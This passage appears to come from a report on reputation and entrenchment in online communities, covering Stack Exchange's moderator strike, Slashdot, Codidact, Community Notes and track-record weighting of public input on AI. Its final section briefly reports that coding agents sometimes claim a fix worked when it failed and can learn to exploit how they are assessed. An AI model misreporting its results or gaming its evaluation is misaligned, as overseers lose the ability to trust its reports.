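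Volunteers who wanted to leave Stack Exchange had no very good alternative. After Cellio's removal, former moderators and others set up Codidact, a similar site owned by a non-profit foundation. It stayed small, and too few volunteers had time to develop the software or bring over Stack Exchange's old posts. One former moderator said that communities fragment rather than migrate. Some members moved to Codidact completely in 2023, while others stayed on Stack Exchange because it had far more people to answer their questions.

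The interviewees had spent an average of ten years on the network, and none had spent fewer than five. Eight were current or former moderators or employees. Wu and colleagues recruited partly through the strikers' chat server and held the interviews more than a year after the strike, when people already had a settled account of it. The quarrels of 2019 are well documented, so distrust almost certainly came before the strike. It is less certain that the strike depended on that distrust, because a secret order to stop enforcing a popular rule might have angered even moderators who trusted the company completely. The signatures are public, so a researcher could check whether moderators elected after 2020 were less likely to join the strike than those who had lived through the Cellio affair.

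### Power over posts, but not over the rules

Reputation gave the volunteers power over posts. The May instruction applied to elected moderators, who sign an agreement with the company, and it seems to have left high-reputation users free to vote to delete AI-written answers. But no amount of reputation gave users a say in the licence, the code of conduct, who worked for the company, or the reputation thresholds. When the company doubled the points for question upvotes, less than two months after removing Cellio, even Jon Skeet had no vote on the change. The strikers had leverage because they did unpaid work that the company needed, and they would have had the same leverage on a site without points.

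The volunteers can also look like insiders defending their own privileges. Wu and colleagues report that members resented a proposal to let people vote without first earning reputation, an idea the company later tried. Members saw the threshold as quality control, and they may have been right, but everyone defending it had passed it long ago. The August agreement likewise gave only moderators the guaranteed review period and the vote on the company's conduct. No newcomer suspended in Pakistan or Bangladesh took part in the negotiations. The ban that the strikers fought to enforce has also not been clearly shown to improve answers.

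This reading fits the dispute over voting better than the strike. Free copies of the data mostly benefit people outside the site, and the strikers were trying to restore powers that moderators had used for months, not to gain new ones over ordinary users.

There is a reasonable case for letting the company act without the volunteers' consent. More than 100 million people visit the network each month, and hardly any of them take part in Meta. The people who would gain most from lower thresholds or fairer suspensions are the least likely to take part. A rule protecting a minority, such as the one on pronouns, would offer little protection if established members had to approve it first. The company also carries the legal and financial risk, and by June 2023 it was saying openly that Stack Overflow was losing users faster than it gained them.

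These are good reasons not to give moderators a veto. Wu and colleagues suggest that a community representative on the company's board could have a veto over moderation policy for the whole network. If only moderators and high-reputation users chose the representative, the people who already control posts would also gain control over the rules. But the company could have kept the final decision in May 2023 and still told the public what it had told its moderators.

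## Which designs keep early members from holding on to power?

Someone who earned 20,000 points on Stack Overflow by 2012 and hasn't posted since can still vote to delete other people's answers. One remedy is to let points expire. Other sites lend powers for a few days at a time, base each power on a member's record in the same task, open some powers to everyone, or require agreement between people who usually disagree. Their designers were mostly trying to solve other problems, such as spam and partisan voting, so there is more evidence on how well these systems run than on whether they reduce early members' power.

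### Points that expire

If a score loses half its value every $h$ years, a person who starts with $r_0$ points and earns no more has, after $t$ years,

$$r(t) = r_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

With a half-life of two years, 20,000 points fall to 5,000 after four years. They drop below 3,000, the score needed to vote to close questions, after about 5.5 years ($2 \times \log_2(20{,}000/3{,}000)$).

On Stack Overflow, however, old answers keep earning points after their authors stop writing. The score of someone who earns $g$ points a year settles at $gh/\ln 2$, or about $2.9g$ when the half-life $h$ is two years. Staying above 3,000 therefore takes about 1,040 points a year. Five old answers that each gain two upvotes a month would supply that for as long as the traffic lasted. To remove this advantage, the site would have to count only votes on recent posts, or base privileges on what people do instead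 of on their points.

Discourse, the forum software that Jeff Atwood co-founded after leaving Stack Overflow, bases privileges mainly on members' activity. Its third trust level lets members rename and move other people's discussions. By default, they must have visited on at least half of the last 100 days, and have read, replied and exchanged "likes" with others during that period. Members who fall short can lose the level. The two levels below it don't lapse in this way, and staff appoint people to the one above. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether this system brings new people into the third level. It favours those with time to visit every other day, and may exclude good moderators who have less time, such as new parents.

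A score that forgets quickly can also reward cheating. Chen, Xu and Whinston (2009), in *Moderated Online Communities and User-Generated Content*, modelled a site where a commenter's reputation depends only on their last comment. Some commenters always give their honest opinion. The others are opportunists who make an effort only if

$$\alpha + \beta(v_1 - v_0) > c$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a moderator checks the comment at once, $\beta$ is the weight the person gives to the future, $v_1 - v_0$ is the extra value of having a high reputation, and $c$ is the cost of the effort. When moderators watch people with low reputation more closely, opportunists may work hard in one period to gain a high reputation and exploit it in the next. Comments from people with high reputation can then be worse, on average, than those from people with low reputation.

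Stack Overflow's monitoring is uneven in the same way, since it reviews suggested edits only from users below 2,000 points. But the model is extreme in that one good comment fully restores a reputation. With a half-life of two years, the cycle would be much slower and cheating less attractive.

The larger obstacle to expiry on Stack Overflow today is how little reputation there is to earn. By the earlier estimate, one answer to each new question in July 2026 would earn 10,000 to 22,000 points in total. At that rate, new answers could keep only about 120 to 260 people above 3,000 points. If reputation expired, the thresholds would have to be much lower, or hardly anyone would be able to close questions.

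### Powers on loan

On Slashdot, the technology news site whose karma scores influenced Stack Overflow's reputation system, only paid staff could moderate permanently. As Chen and colleagues describe, the software picked other moderators at random from users whose high karma made them eligible. Each moderator got five points to use within three days. A point raised or lowered a comment's score by one, on a scale from −1 to 5, and readers could hide comments below a score of their choice. Other users, called meta-moderators, then judged whether individual decisions were fair. Their verdicts affected a moderator's karma and therefore the moderator's chance of being picked again.

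Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of Slashdot's logs from the summer of 2003. There were 24,069 moderators, and the median moderator made seven decisions. The busiest volunteer made 164 of the 293,608 decisions, while staff, who had unlimited points, made 2.4 percent. Nearly a third of the moderators posted no comments in those two months, so people who mostly read the site also moderated.

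Stack Overflow's closing system lets a small group make a much larger share of the decisions than Slashdot's moderation system does. In early 2013, as few as 120 people voting up to the daily limit could have cast a month's close votes. At the average pace of Slashdot's moderators, about six decisions a month, casting that many votes would have taken roughly 14,000 people.

Meta-moderators agreed with 92 percent of the decisions they judged, but they came from the same community as the moderators, so this is evidence of shared standards more than of accuracy. They agreed with 94 percent of decisions to raise a comment's score and 77 percent of decisions to lower it. Closing and deleting are also negative decisions, so 77 percent is probably the better guide to what rotation would achieve on Stack Overflow.

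The system was slow and left many mistakes uncorrected. More than 40 percent of the comments that reached a score of 4 took about three hours or longer to do so, and by then a typical discussion was half over. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators thought a comment had been unfairly marked down, another moderator raised it again only 40 percent of the time. Comments with low scores fared worst, probably because fewer moderators saw them.

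Rotating moderators didn't remove the advantage of being early or well regarded. Moderators rated 59 percent of the first fifth of comments on a story and 7 percent of the last fifth. Lampe and Resnick found that early comments still did better after they controlled for length, anonymity and the author's karma. Comments by users with especially high karma could also start a point higher than other users'. Rotation kept anyone from holding on to moderating power, but eligibility to moderate still depended on past approval.

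### Powers earned task by task

Codidact, a non-profit alternative to Stack Exchange, replaced the single scale of reputation-based privileges with abilities that users earn separately. Codidact's *Coming soon* says people should gain these abilities from their record in related work, not because one answer happened to become popular.

| Ability | Record that earns it |
|---|---|
| Vote and comment anywhere on the site | Well-received posts |
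| Edit other people's posts without review | Accepted edit suggestions |
| Create tags and edit their descriptions | More accepted edit suggestions |
| Vote to put questions on hold or reopen them | Well-received posts and accepted flags |
| Vote to delete posts, and lock them temporarily | Well-received posts and accepted flags |

Codidact still displays reputation scores, but they no longer unlock anything. Even new members can vote and comment on their own questions. Each community can set its own thresholds, with lower defaults for young sites.

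When Codidact announced the change, it warned that some high-reputation members would have to go back to suggesting edits. It considered letting them keep their old powers but found this too complicated. The change was a rare case of a site taking powers away from established members because they hadn't done the relevant work.

The study of suggested edits on Stack Overflow gives some evidence for the principle. An editor's past acceptance rate was a better predictor than reputation of whether reviewers would accept the next edit. But Codidact's communities are small, and nobody seems to have measured whether its abilities produce better decisions or a more varied group of decision-makers.

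Granting privileges for accepted edits and flags could also let established members keep control by choosing successors who agree with them, even if every newcomer had to pass a relevant test. Only people with reviewing powers can accept an edit on Stack Overflow, and only moderators or curators can accept a flag. If these members have a strict view of what belongs on the site, newcomers who share it will qualify sooner. A total reputation score partly avoids this problem because any reader with 15 points can add to an author's reputation.

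Codidact has also had trouble after leaving the lower thresholds in place too long. Its electrical engineering community was more than a year old but still used the settings for new sites, which let everybody vote anywhere from the start. After members complained of suspicious votes, Codidact traced them to a single user and cancelled them. It then asked the community whether to end the new-site settings. Doing so would limit newcomers to voting on answers to their own questions.

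### Votes for people without reputation

In September 2023, Stack Exchange asked two or three sites to volunteer for a trial in which every registered user could vote. It proposed lowering the reputation needed to upvote or downvote to 1 point, and no longer deducting reputation from users who downvoted answers. The company argued that reputation was a simplistic defence against abuse because it didn't reflect how risky or experienced a user was. The moderators of Arqade, the network's video game site, were willing to take part, though they expected extra work.

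The leading reply on Meta pointed out that the sites most likely to volunteer are those that expect little abuse, so a good result there might not hold elsewhere. In April 2024 the company instead announced a trial on Stack Overflow alone, starting with 30,000 users. Several of the site's moderators objected strongly, partly because the company had promised not to force any site to join.

They and others also found faults in the test itself. The company didn't plan to tell users at first that they could vote, so cheats might not notice, or might wait until the change was permanent. Its fraud detection relied on few people having several accounts with enough reputation to vote, a limit that would no longer apply. The plan set no target for participation, so almost any increase could have counted as success. The company postponed the trial, according to the notice on Stack Overflow, and seems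 never to have run it.

The company tried again in 2025 with free votes, which change a post's score but not its author's reputation. Users who don't yet have full voting rights get five a week. Those below 15 points can use them to vote up or down, and those with 15 to 124 points, who can already upvote, can use them to downvote. Downvoting an answer still takes a point from the voter, so an account with only 1 point can't downvote answers. Stack Overflow opened free votes to all eligible users on 15 September and made them permanent a month later.

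By then the site was getting 1,000 to 1,200 free upvotes and 100 to 200 free downvotes a day. At five votes each, that takes at least 1,500 people a week. The company had said that tens of thousands of users a month tried to vote and couldn't, so there was demand. The figures also give little support to the fear that newcomers would downvote indiscriminately, although the penalty for downvoting answers must have held some back. The company hasn't published how much fraud it found or whether free voters were more likely to return.

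Keeping free votes separate from reputation makes them harder to abuse, since a group of new accounts can't use them to raise a friend's privileges. Giving newcomers full votes that count toward reputation could also have strengthened early members. Those votes would have added 10,000 to 12,000 points a day, much of it probably to people who wrote old answers that readers find through search engines. In a day or two, that would match what all the new answers of July 2026 would earn in a month.

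But for the same reason, free votes give newcomers no say in who can edit, close or delete. They can also confuse authors. One user wondered why two upvotes on an answer had brought less reputation than expected. Free votes don't affect automatic bans on asking questions either, so a question with five free upvotes and three ordinary downvotes shows a score of 2 but counts as −3 toward a ban.

Many users rarely vote even after they have earned the right to, so reputation requirements aren't the only barrier to voting. When Stack Overflow showed some of these users a prompt, the number of new monthly voters rose by 3.8 percent.

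### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note only if people with different points of view find it helpful. The network, then called Twitter, launched the feature as Birdwatch in 2021. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for its platforms.

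The scoring method, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Birdwatch*, tries to separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. In simple form, it predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a general average, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint, and X normally publishes notes with an $i_n$ of at least 0.4. The fitting process penalises $i_u$ and $i_n$ more heavily than the viewpoint terms, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible.

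Suppose 950 raters belong to one camp ($f_u = 1$) and 50 to the other ($f_u = -1$), with $\mu = 0.5$ and $i_u = 0$. Everyone in the large camp likes note A and nobody in the small camp does, while 92 percent of each camp likes note B. A simple vote count ranks A first, 950 to 920. Without the penalties, the formula gives A a helpfulness of 0, because viewpoint explains all its ratings, and gives B 0.42.

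Contributors also have to earn the ability to write notes. According to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, new members start with a score of zero and can only rate notes. Their score rises when they reliably identify helpful and unhelpful notes, and at five points they can write their own. Someone who keeps writing unhelpful notes can temporarily lose that ability. Twitter first applied these rules to newcomers and then to existing contributors, as BGR reported in *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, so early members had to meet the same standard.

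*Contributor scores* explains that Community Notes gives more weight to raters who are good at predicting what people with different viewpoints will find helpful. Only ratings made before a note gets its status count toward a rater's record, so people can't build a good record by copying known results. But raters also lose credit for going against the eventual result, which raters with good records have more influence over. A well-informed minority that is often right against the majority could therefore lose influence.

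### Who decides on Community Notes?

Rating on Community Notes is very unevenly shared. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, studied 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people. A fifth of the raters gave about 80 percent of the ratings. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023 and was 0.79 in 2025. The most active raters were also the most polarised, judging by how they rated notes on posts from Republican and Democratic accounts.

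The researchers then ran X's own scoring program without the ten busiest raters. Of 152,565 notes that X would have shown to the public, 4,587 (3 percent) no longer qualified. That is a large effect for ten people in a system that requires agreement between camps, but some notes may have dropped out simply because they had fewer ratings left. The ten raters supplied a great many ratings, and the researchers didn't test the effect of removing the same number at random.

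Note writing is also concentrated. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, updated with data to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found that the top 1 percent of note writers had written 36 percent of the helpful notes since 2024. A few AI programs now write most of the helpful notes.

This isn't necessarily entrenchment, because the most active people may change from year to year. Only 31 percent of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2024 were still writing a year later, down from 40 percent of those who had started a year earlier. Neither study reports when the busiest contributors joined.

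Keeping contributors is a separate problem. Only about one note in ten is published, which must be discouraging. To see whether publication keeps people writing, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the threshold for publication with those who just missed it. Publication raised the chance of writing a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5, so the true effect could be zero. When a fault hid all notes from X in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57 percent of its usual level, which suggests that many, though not all, care whether anyone sees their notes.

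Requiring agreement between camps makes cheating harder, because a crowd of fake accounts with the same opinion achieves little. But *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that a coordinated group can fake agreement if it understands how others rate. In simulations by Truong, Wu and colleagues (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025), the scoring method broke down completely when 5 to 20 percent of raters acted in bad faith, depending on how polarised the others were. It made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. X's full system has extra defences against coordinated rating, so these results probably exaggerate the danger.

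Stack Overflow could use a similar rule for closing questions. The software could identify who usually votes to close questions and who usually votes to leave them open, and require close votes from both groups. Three users who usually vote to close could then no longer close a question by themselves. But if agreement were as rare as it is on Community Notes, most disputed questions would stay open, and curators could reasonably object.

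### Comparing the designs

| Design | Entrenchment | Manipulation | Volunteers' motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring points | Strong remedy if only recent work counts, weak if old answers still earn | People can build up a score and then exploit it | Hard on those who can't contribute steadily |
| Rotation | Nobody keeps the power, but past approval decides who is eligible | A group can't choose when its members get a turn | Asks little of each person but needs many people |
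| Powers earned by task | Established members must qualify too, but they also judge newcomers | One popular answer no longer brings control over other people's posts | Rewards people who prefer editing to answering |
| Free votes | Little effect, since they don't change who can close or delete | Weekly limit, and no reputation to gain | At least 1,500 voters a week; effect on retention unknown |
| Agreement between camps | Limits a dominant camp, not long-standing members as such | Better than counting votes, but open to coordinated groups | Most notes never appear, and fewer authors stay |

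Rotation is the best-supported way to decide which questions to close, because Slashdot used it with thousands of moderators and it kept each volunteer's share of the decisions tiny. Choosing moderators by their record of accurate flags and reviews, rather than by general karma, would address rotation's main weakness. A site as small as Stack Overflow is now might struggle to find enough people for the rotation.

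A site could leave everyone's public reputation score alone, as Codidact does, and make only the powers temporary. The usual objection to taking powers away is that volunteers would stop working, and Bregolin found that people who lost the editing privilege edited less. But in Jiang's simulation, people's willingness to contribute depended far more on reputation than on privileges.

None of these studies measures entrenchment directly, although the data to do so exist. X publishes every rating on Community Notes, so a researcher could group the ratings by the year each rater first took part. If people who started in 2021 and 2022 still give far more ratings each than equally experienced members of later groups, early arrival has probably brought lasting influence. If the later groups catch up, the concentration of ratings mostly reflects how much time a few people are willing to spend.

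## Would track-record weighting of public input on AI favour those who joined first?

Companies that build AI models have started asking the public how those models should behave. They could count everyone's answers equally, or they could use track-record weighting, which gives more weight to people whose earlier contributions others judged well. Stack Overflow's privileges are a crude form of this. None of the main public-input exercises so far seems to have used it, so the arguments for and against it depend mostly on arithmetic and on evidence from volunteer projects that scored contributors for other purposes.

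### Whom the developers asked

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted on. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 people who matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own.

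That rule is the closest any of these exercises came to a reputation threshold, but people met it just by voting, whatever anyone thought of their votes. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper gives 34 per person, which is actually the number of votes per statement.)

The researchers did weight votes in a different way. Software sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, one nearly twice the size of the other. It then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the share of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

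$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement that 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller group liked would score 0.48, while one that 85 percent of each group liked would score 0.72, about the researchers' cutoff. The two groups had roughly equal influence, so each member of the smaller group had nearly twice as much as a member of the larger one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. This is fair in that people who opposed a principle still got a model trained on it, but the scoring protected a minority more than a simple vote would have.

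OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, which followed pilot studies of similar size. Participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Someone who reviewed 20 prompts supplied four times as many rankings as someone who reviewed five, but the company describes no adjustment for the quality of participants' earlier rankings.

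In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans. It weighted their answers only to make the sample match the population by state, age, gender, education and race. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) questioned 1,041 people in 64 countries for an exercise published in May. A Stanford forum on how AI agents should behave drew nationally representative samples from the United States and India.

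*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested AI agents that interviewed people and then argued on their behalf about how to divide a budget for AI safety. The 746 participants preferred this approach to giving their views to a single AI model, though most would rather have joined the discussion themselves.

Although each agent sent one message per round, some had more influence than others. In 5,947 trial discussions with simulated people, agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes when that person had told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence, so going first is not always an advantage, though it was for comments on Slashdot.

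### Volunteers who kept score

OpenAssistant, a project to collect free training data for AI assistants, looked much more like Stack Overflow. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that over 13,500 volunteers helped produce 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of their quality. Volunteers earned points for each task, and more if others later ranked their replies highly. They could lose points for replies that others marked as spam. The site had levels that showed veteran status, and leaderboards that included an all-time ranking. The organisers also considered a form of reputation gating, in which high scorers would get first choice of the more interesting tasks.

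But points did not affect how much a person's judgments counted, so a beginner's ranking had the same weight as a veteran's. Several volunteers ranked the replies to each message, and software merged their rankings by counting, for each pair of replies, how many people preferred one to the other. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, then all three prefer A to C and two of the three prefer A to B. The software applied the strongest preferences first and skipped any that would contradict those it had already applied.

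Influence was still concentrated, because some people did far more of the work than others. Kilcher and colleagues say a small number of "power users" supplied a significant share of the data, and warn that the data probably over-represents those users' values. They also report that 89.1 percent of the annotators were men, with a median age of 26. Those figures come from a survey of 270 people on the project's chat server, about 2 percent of the volunteers, so the true figures could be quite different. Nobody seems to have published when the most active volunteers joined.

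*Aya Dataset* (2024) gives a more extreme case. In 12 of the languages this volunteer project covered, the five most active people supplied every example, and for Zulu and Sindhi, one person did.

Hiring people can prevent this. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 paid annotators in five countries compared answers from AI models. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so the busiest supplied at most about half a percent of the total.

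### The case for weighting

Open participation attracts careless and fake contributions. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept only 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant suggestions. OpenAssistant banned volunteers for pasting text from ChatGPT. Today's models can write thousands of plausible opinions under different names, so the problem has almost certainly worsened.

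Track-record weighting limits the influence of duplicate accounts and careless answers without anybody having to read every submission. If new accounts start with little influence, a person who creates five hundred of them gains little until each has built up a record, which takes time and money. People who click at random lose influence as their mistakes accumulate, while careful readers gain it, so everybody has a reason to read each question carefully.

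A track record requires a way to recognise the same person later. The French government's site for comparing AI models has no accounts, to protect privacy and make it easier to take part. According to *compar:IA* (2026), this means the site can't correct for the kinds of people who use it. It also couldn't weight users' input by track record.

### Estimating who is reliable

A developer that wants to weight people's input needs to know whose judgments are good, usually without knowing the right answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing this, using the example of doctors who disagree about the same patients. It infers each person's reliability from how often they agree with the others.

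For yes-or-no questions, a simple version starts by assuming that the majority is right about everything. It estimates each rater's accuracy by comparing their answers with the majority's. Then it works out the answers again, giving the more accurate raters more weight, and uses the new answers to re-estimate everyone's accuracy. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing. If rater $j$ is right with probability $p_j$, the best weight for their vote is

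$$w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

Someone who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4. One of the first kind therefore outvotes five of the second kind, even if all five agree. (Dawid and Skene's full method also allows for people who make one type of mistake more than another, and it works with probabilities instead of firm answers.)

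The method assumes that each question has one true answer and that raters make their mistakes independently. Both assumptions are reasonable for questions such as whether a patient has a fever or a program runs. Careful raters then agree because they are observing the same fact, while careless raters' answers vary.

Questions of value have no such outside answer. Suppose a hundred people answer twenty questions about how an AI model should behave. They all agree on ten, and on the other ten the same sixty disagree with the same forty. The method treats the sixty as right every time, so it scores the forty as right on only ten of the twenty questions. Their accuracy is therefore 50 percent, which gives them a weight of $\ln 1$, or zero. They would have no influence, even if they had answered every question carefully and consistently.

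If the two sides disagreed on twelve of the twenty questions, the minority's accuracy would be 40 percent. Its weight would then be negative, so each of its votes would count for the other side.

Written instructions can make a question of value more like a question of fact, though whoever writes them still decides the question of value. OpenAssistant told its volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the project's guidelines, not by personal beliefs. A volunteer can be wrong about how well a reply follows the guidelines, so disagreement with the others is some evidence of carelessness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* asked people for their own opinions, so the same disagreement would be part of what the researchers wanted to learn.

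### When the majority changes

A simpler rule shows how weighting can preserve a majority that no longer exists. Sixty members of a panel hold view A and forty hold view B. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and each time a person's side loses a dispute, that person's weight falls by 10 percent. A wins the first ten disputes, which leaves the forty B supporters with a combined weight of

$$40 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 14$$

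Then fifty more B supporters join, so B has 90 of the 150 members. The outcome of the next dispute depends on how much weight the newcomers start with.

| Newcomers' starting weight | A's sixty | B's original forty | B's fifty newcomers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 14 | 50 | B wins, 64 to 60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 14 | 25 | B loses, 39 to 60 |

B wins only if the newcomers start with more than 92 percent of full weight. If they start with half, B needs 93 newcomers, for a total of 133 supporters against A's 60. If B loses again, its 90 members would enter the next dispute with a combined weight of 35.

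This result depends entirely on the order in which people arrived. If all 150 had been there from the start, B would have won every dispute, and A's sixty would have had a combined weight of 21 after ten disputes.

But this rule favours people who held the majority view early on, not everyone who joined first. B's original forty now have a weight of 0.35 each, less than the 0.5 a newcomer starts with. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, downvotes subtract so little reputation that early members keep their privileges even when they are often in the minority.

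The example depends on the same people siding together from one dispute to the next. If alliances changed with each dispute, everyone would lose about equally often, and their weights would stay close together. Public opinion about AI may sometimes be like that. In Collective Constitutional AI, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with the median statement was 75 percentage points, so most statements didn't divide people much. The danger is greatest on the few subjects where the same groups repeatedly disagree, which are also the ones where a developer most needs to know what the public thinks.

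Starting newcomers at full weight would solve B's problem, but it would also give five hundred fake accounts full weight on their first day. A lower starting weight protects the panel from fake accounts only because it applies to every newcomer. The joining dates don't show whether B's fifty newcomers are fifty people with a different view or one person with fifty accounts.

Letting old losses expire has a limited effect. If only the last three disputes counted and newcomers had half weight, B would have a weight of 54 and would still lose.

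A better approach is to judge how carefully people answer, separately from their opinions. A developer could mix in a few questions with known answers, or ask the same question twice, some weeks apart, to check for contradictions. It could leave out those who repeatedly fail and count everyone else equally. But people reading in a second language can get the known-answer questions wrong, and people may change an earlier answer after thinking about it more. AI programs would also pass most of these tests, so the developer would still need to check that each account belongs to a real person.

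### How far the comparison with Stack Overflow holds

Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, distinguishes between feedback from AI users, people whom researchers recruit, and anyone who chooses to report something. Users and volunteers who keep coming back can build up a record. Like Stack Overflow, OpenAssistant had open entry, permanent scores and a small group that did much of the work. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, warn that systems designed to maximise engagement can let small groups of very active users with extreme views crowd out moderate ones. If a project like OpenAssistant also weighted people by their records, it could become entrenched as in the example.

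A freshly drawn survey sample has no early members. Everyone joins at about the same time, answers once and leaves, and the next survey uses other people, so nobody can build up influence over later rounds. Track records could still affect who is recruited, because survey companies use the same panels repeatedly and may prefer members who have been reliable before. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform that is closer to a standing group. Its AI agents persist and can take part on behalf of people who are away, so an agent could build its own track record.

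Even a fresh sample can favour people who took up AI early. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a March 2023 poll in which 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority.

Anthropic's survey gives some idea of what would happen if experienced users' views counted for more. About 6 percent of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. Nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30 percent of the public. They worried less than the public about every harm the survey listed and were much less likely to want AI development slowed. However, 74 percent wanted the government involved in regulating AI, about the same as the 71 percent of all respondents who did.

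If each of these users counted ten times as much as anyone else, they would have 39 percent of the total weight. The survey would then understate public worry but show about the same support for regulation. These users adopted AI early rather than joining a panel early, but a record that grows with use would still favour them. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) instead recommends giving more weight to people who don't use AI chat programs.

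Whether developers consult volunteers or fresh samples, they keep the final decision. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the changes suggested by its participants' rankings, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers decided which statements were duplicates or irrelevant and how many principles to keep. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a rule alone does not enable a model to report anything. OpenAssistant's moderators could delete any message, and whoever trains a model on the data can choose which parts to use. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes more generally that organisations can accept community input selectively while keeping control of the agenda.

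An entrenched group of advisers has less power than Stack Overflow's high-reputation users, who can close a question themselves but can't change the site's rules. Weighting could still increase the developer's power. A developer that sets the starting weight and the penalty for losing decides how quickly a minority loses its say, and can still present the result as what the public wants.

### When an AI agent has its owner's reputation behind it

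Stack Overflow has begun to apply reputation to AI programs too. On 10 June 2026 it opened a trial of Stack Overflow for Agents, where coding agents (AI programs that write and run code largely on their own) can look up solutions and post what they have worked out. Developers claim their agents through their own Stack Overflow accounts, and the company says an agent's performance and accuracy are "directly tied to your established human reputation" (Stack Overflow, 2026).

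Agents earn reputation on the new site by checking other agents' posts rather than by writing their own. According to goncalovelosa, in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, an agent that tries a solution reports whether it worked as written, worked with changes or failed, and the site gives these reports more weight than votes. Track-record weighting suits such reports much better than it suits questions of value, because a fix either works in a given setting or it doesn't. But agents report their own results, and they sometimes claim success when a fix has failed.

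The announcement doesn't explain what the link to the owner's reputation does. If it only makes owners answerable for what their agents post, it gives early members no advantage. But if a high score makes an agent's posts or reports count for more, someone who earned 50,000 points by 2012 would start ahead on a site that opened in 2026. The announcement's sample profile shows an agent belonging to Prashanth Chandrasekar, the company's chief executive, next to his score of 101. A new account with the association bonus has the same score, so his score doesn't show how well he supervises an agent.

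Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue in *AgentReputation* that existing reputation systems fail for AI agents partly because skill at one task doesn't reliably carry over to another, and partly because agents can learn to exploit the way they are assessed. Transferring a person's reputation to their agent is even harder to justify, because the owner earned the points by answering questions, while the agent's ability depends largely on the model it runs on, which the owner can replace overnight.

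The human check on posts may also be weaker than it sounds. InfoQ (2026) reports that every post needs review and approval before publication. But the company says that a file of instructions tells the agent to show its owner the draft first, which works only if the agent obeys and the owner reads the draft.

Stack Overflow's regular users did not welcome the project. According to goncalovelosa, the announcement on Meta had a score of −48, and all twelve replies were critical. In the most popular reply, a user asked how the company expected to make money from the project. The company could at least show whether early members have an advantage by publishing how it ranks agents' reports, and whether agents whose owners joined before 2012 rank higher than equally accurate agents with newer owners.
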